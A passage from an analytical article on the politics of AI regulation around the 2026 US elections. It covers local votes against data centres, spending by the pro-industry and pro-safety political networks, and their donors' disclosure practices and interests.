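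Local votes on data centres are more informative, because people could vote on the question directly without choosing a party. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted to restrict them, so the tallies differ slightly, but the result is clear in both. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) adds that most Republicans opposed having a new one in their area. These votes are good evidence of a backlash against the industry but weak evidence of concern about frontier-model safety, since a town that turns down a data centre may be worried about water, noise and electricity bills.

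The industry can also lose an election and still get much of what it wants in Congress, because stopping a bill is much easier than passing one. After the vote, Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats will have.

### Technology money on both sides

The election spending complicates the claim that billionaires are behind AI safety, because money from technology fortunes funded both networks. NDTV Profit describes both as promoters of AI, and neither supported stopping AI development altogether.

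Leading the Future raised more money than Public First, but Public First spent more on the elections by NDTV Profit's count, so Sacks's allies can fairly say that the safety side was not outspent in this contest. More broadly, though, the safety side has less money behind it. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million to political causes over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller and colleagues. Innovation Council Action, a newer group that wants less regulation, has pledged about $100 million, The Next Web (2026) reports.

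The safety side has the weaker record on disclosure. Leading the Future's biggest donors are named in federal filings, although its network includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, which can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. Public First has received millions of dollars from people whose identities aren't public, and its refusal to publish its list of donors is awkward for an organisation that wants AI companies to publish their safety plans. Anthropic announced its own gifts and barred their use in elections, but this restriction has less effect than it seems to, because a group that uses one donor's money for public education can spend other donors' money on campaigns.

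The donors' interests differ too. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and would benefit directly from lighter rules, while Anthropic would have to obey the rules it asks for. Guardrails Alliance, co-founded by an oil heiress, has the least obvious stake in the technology.
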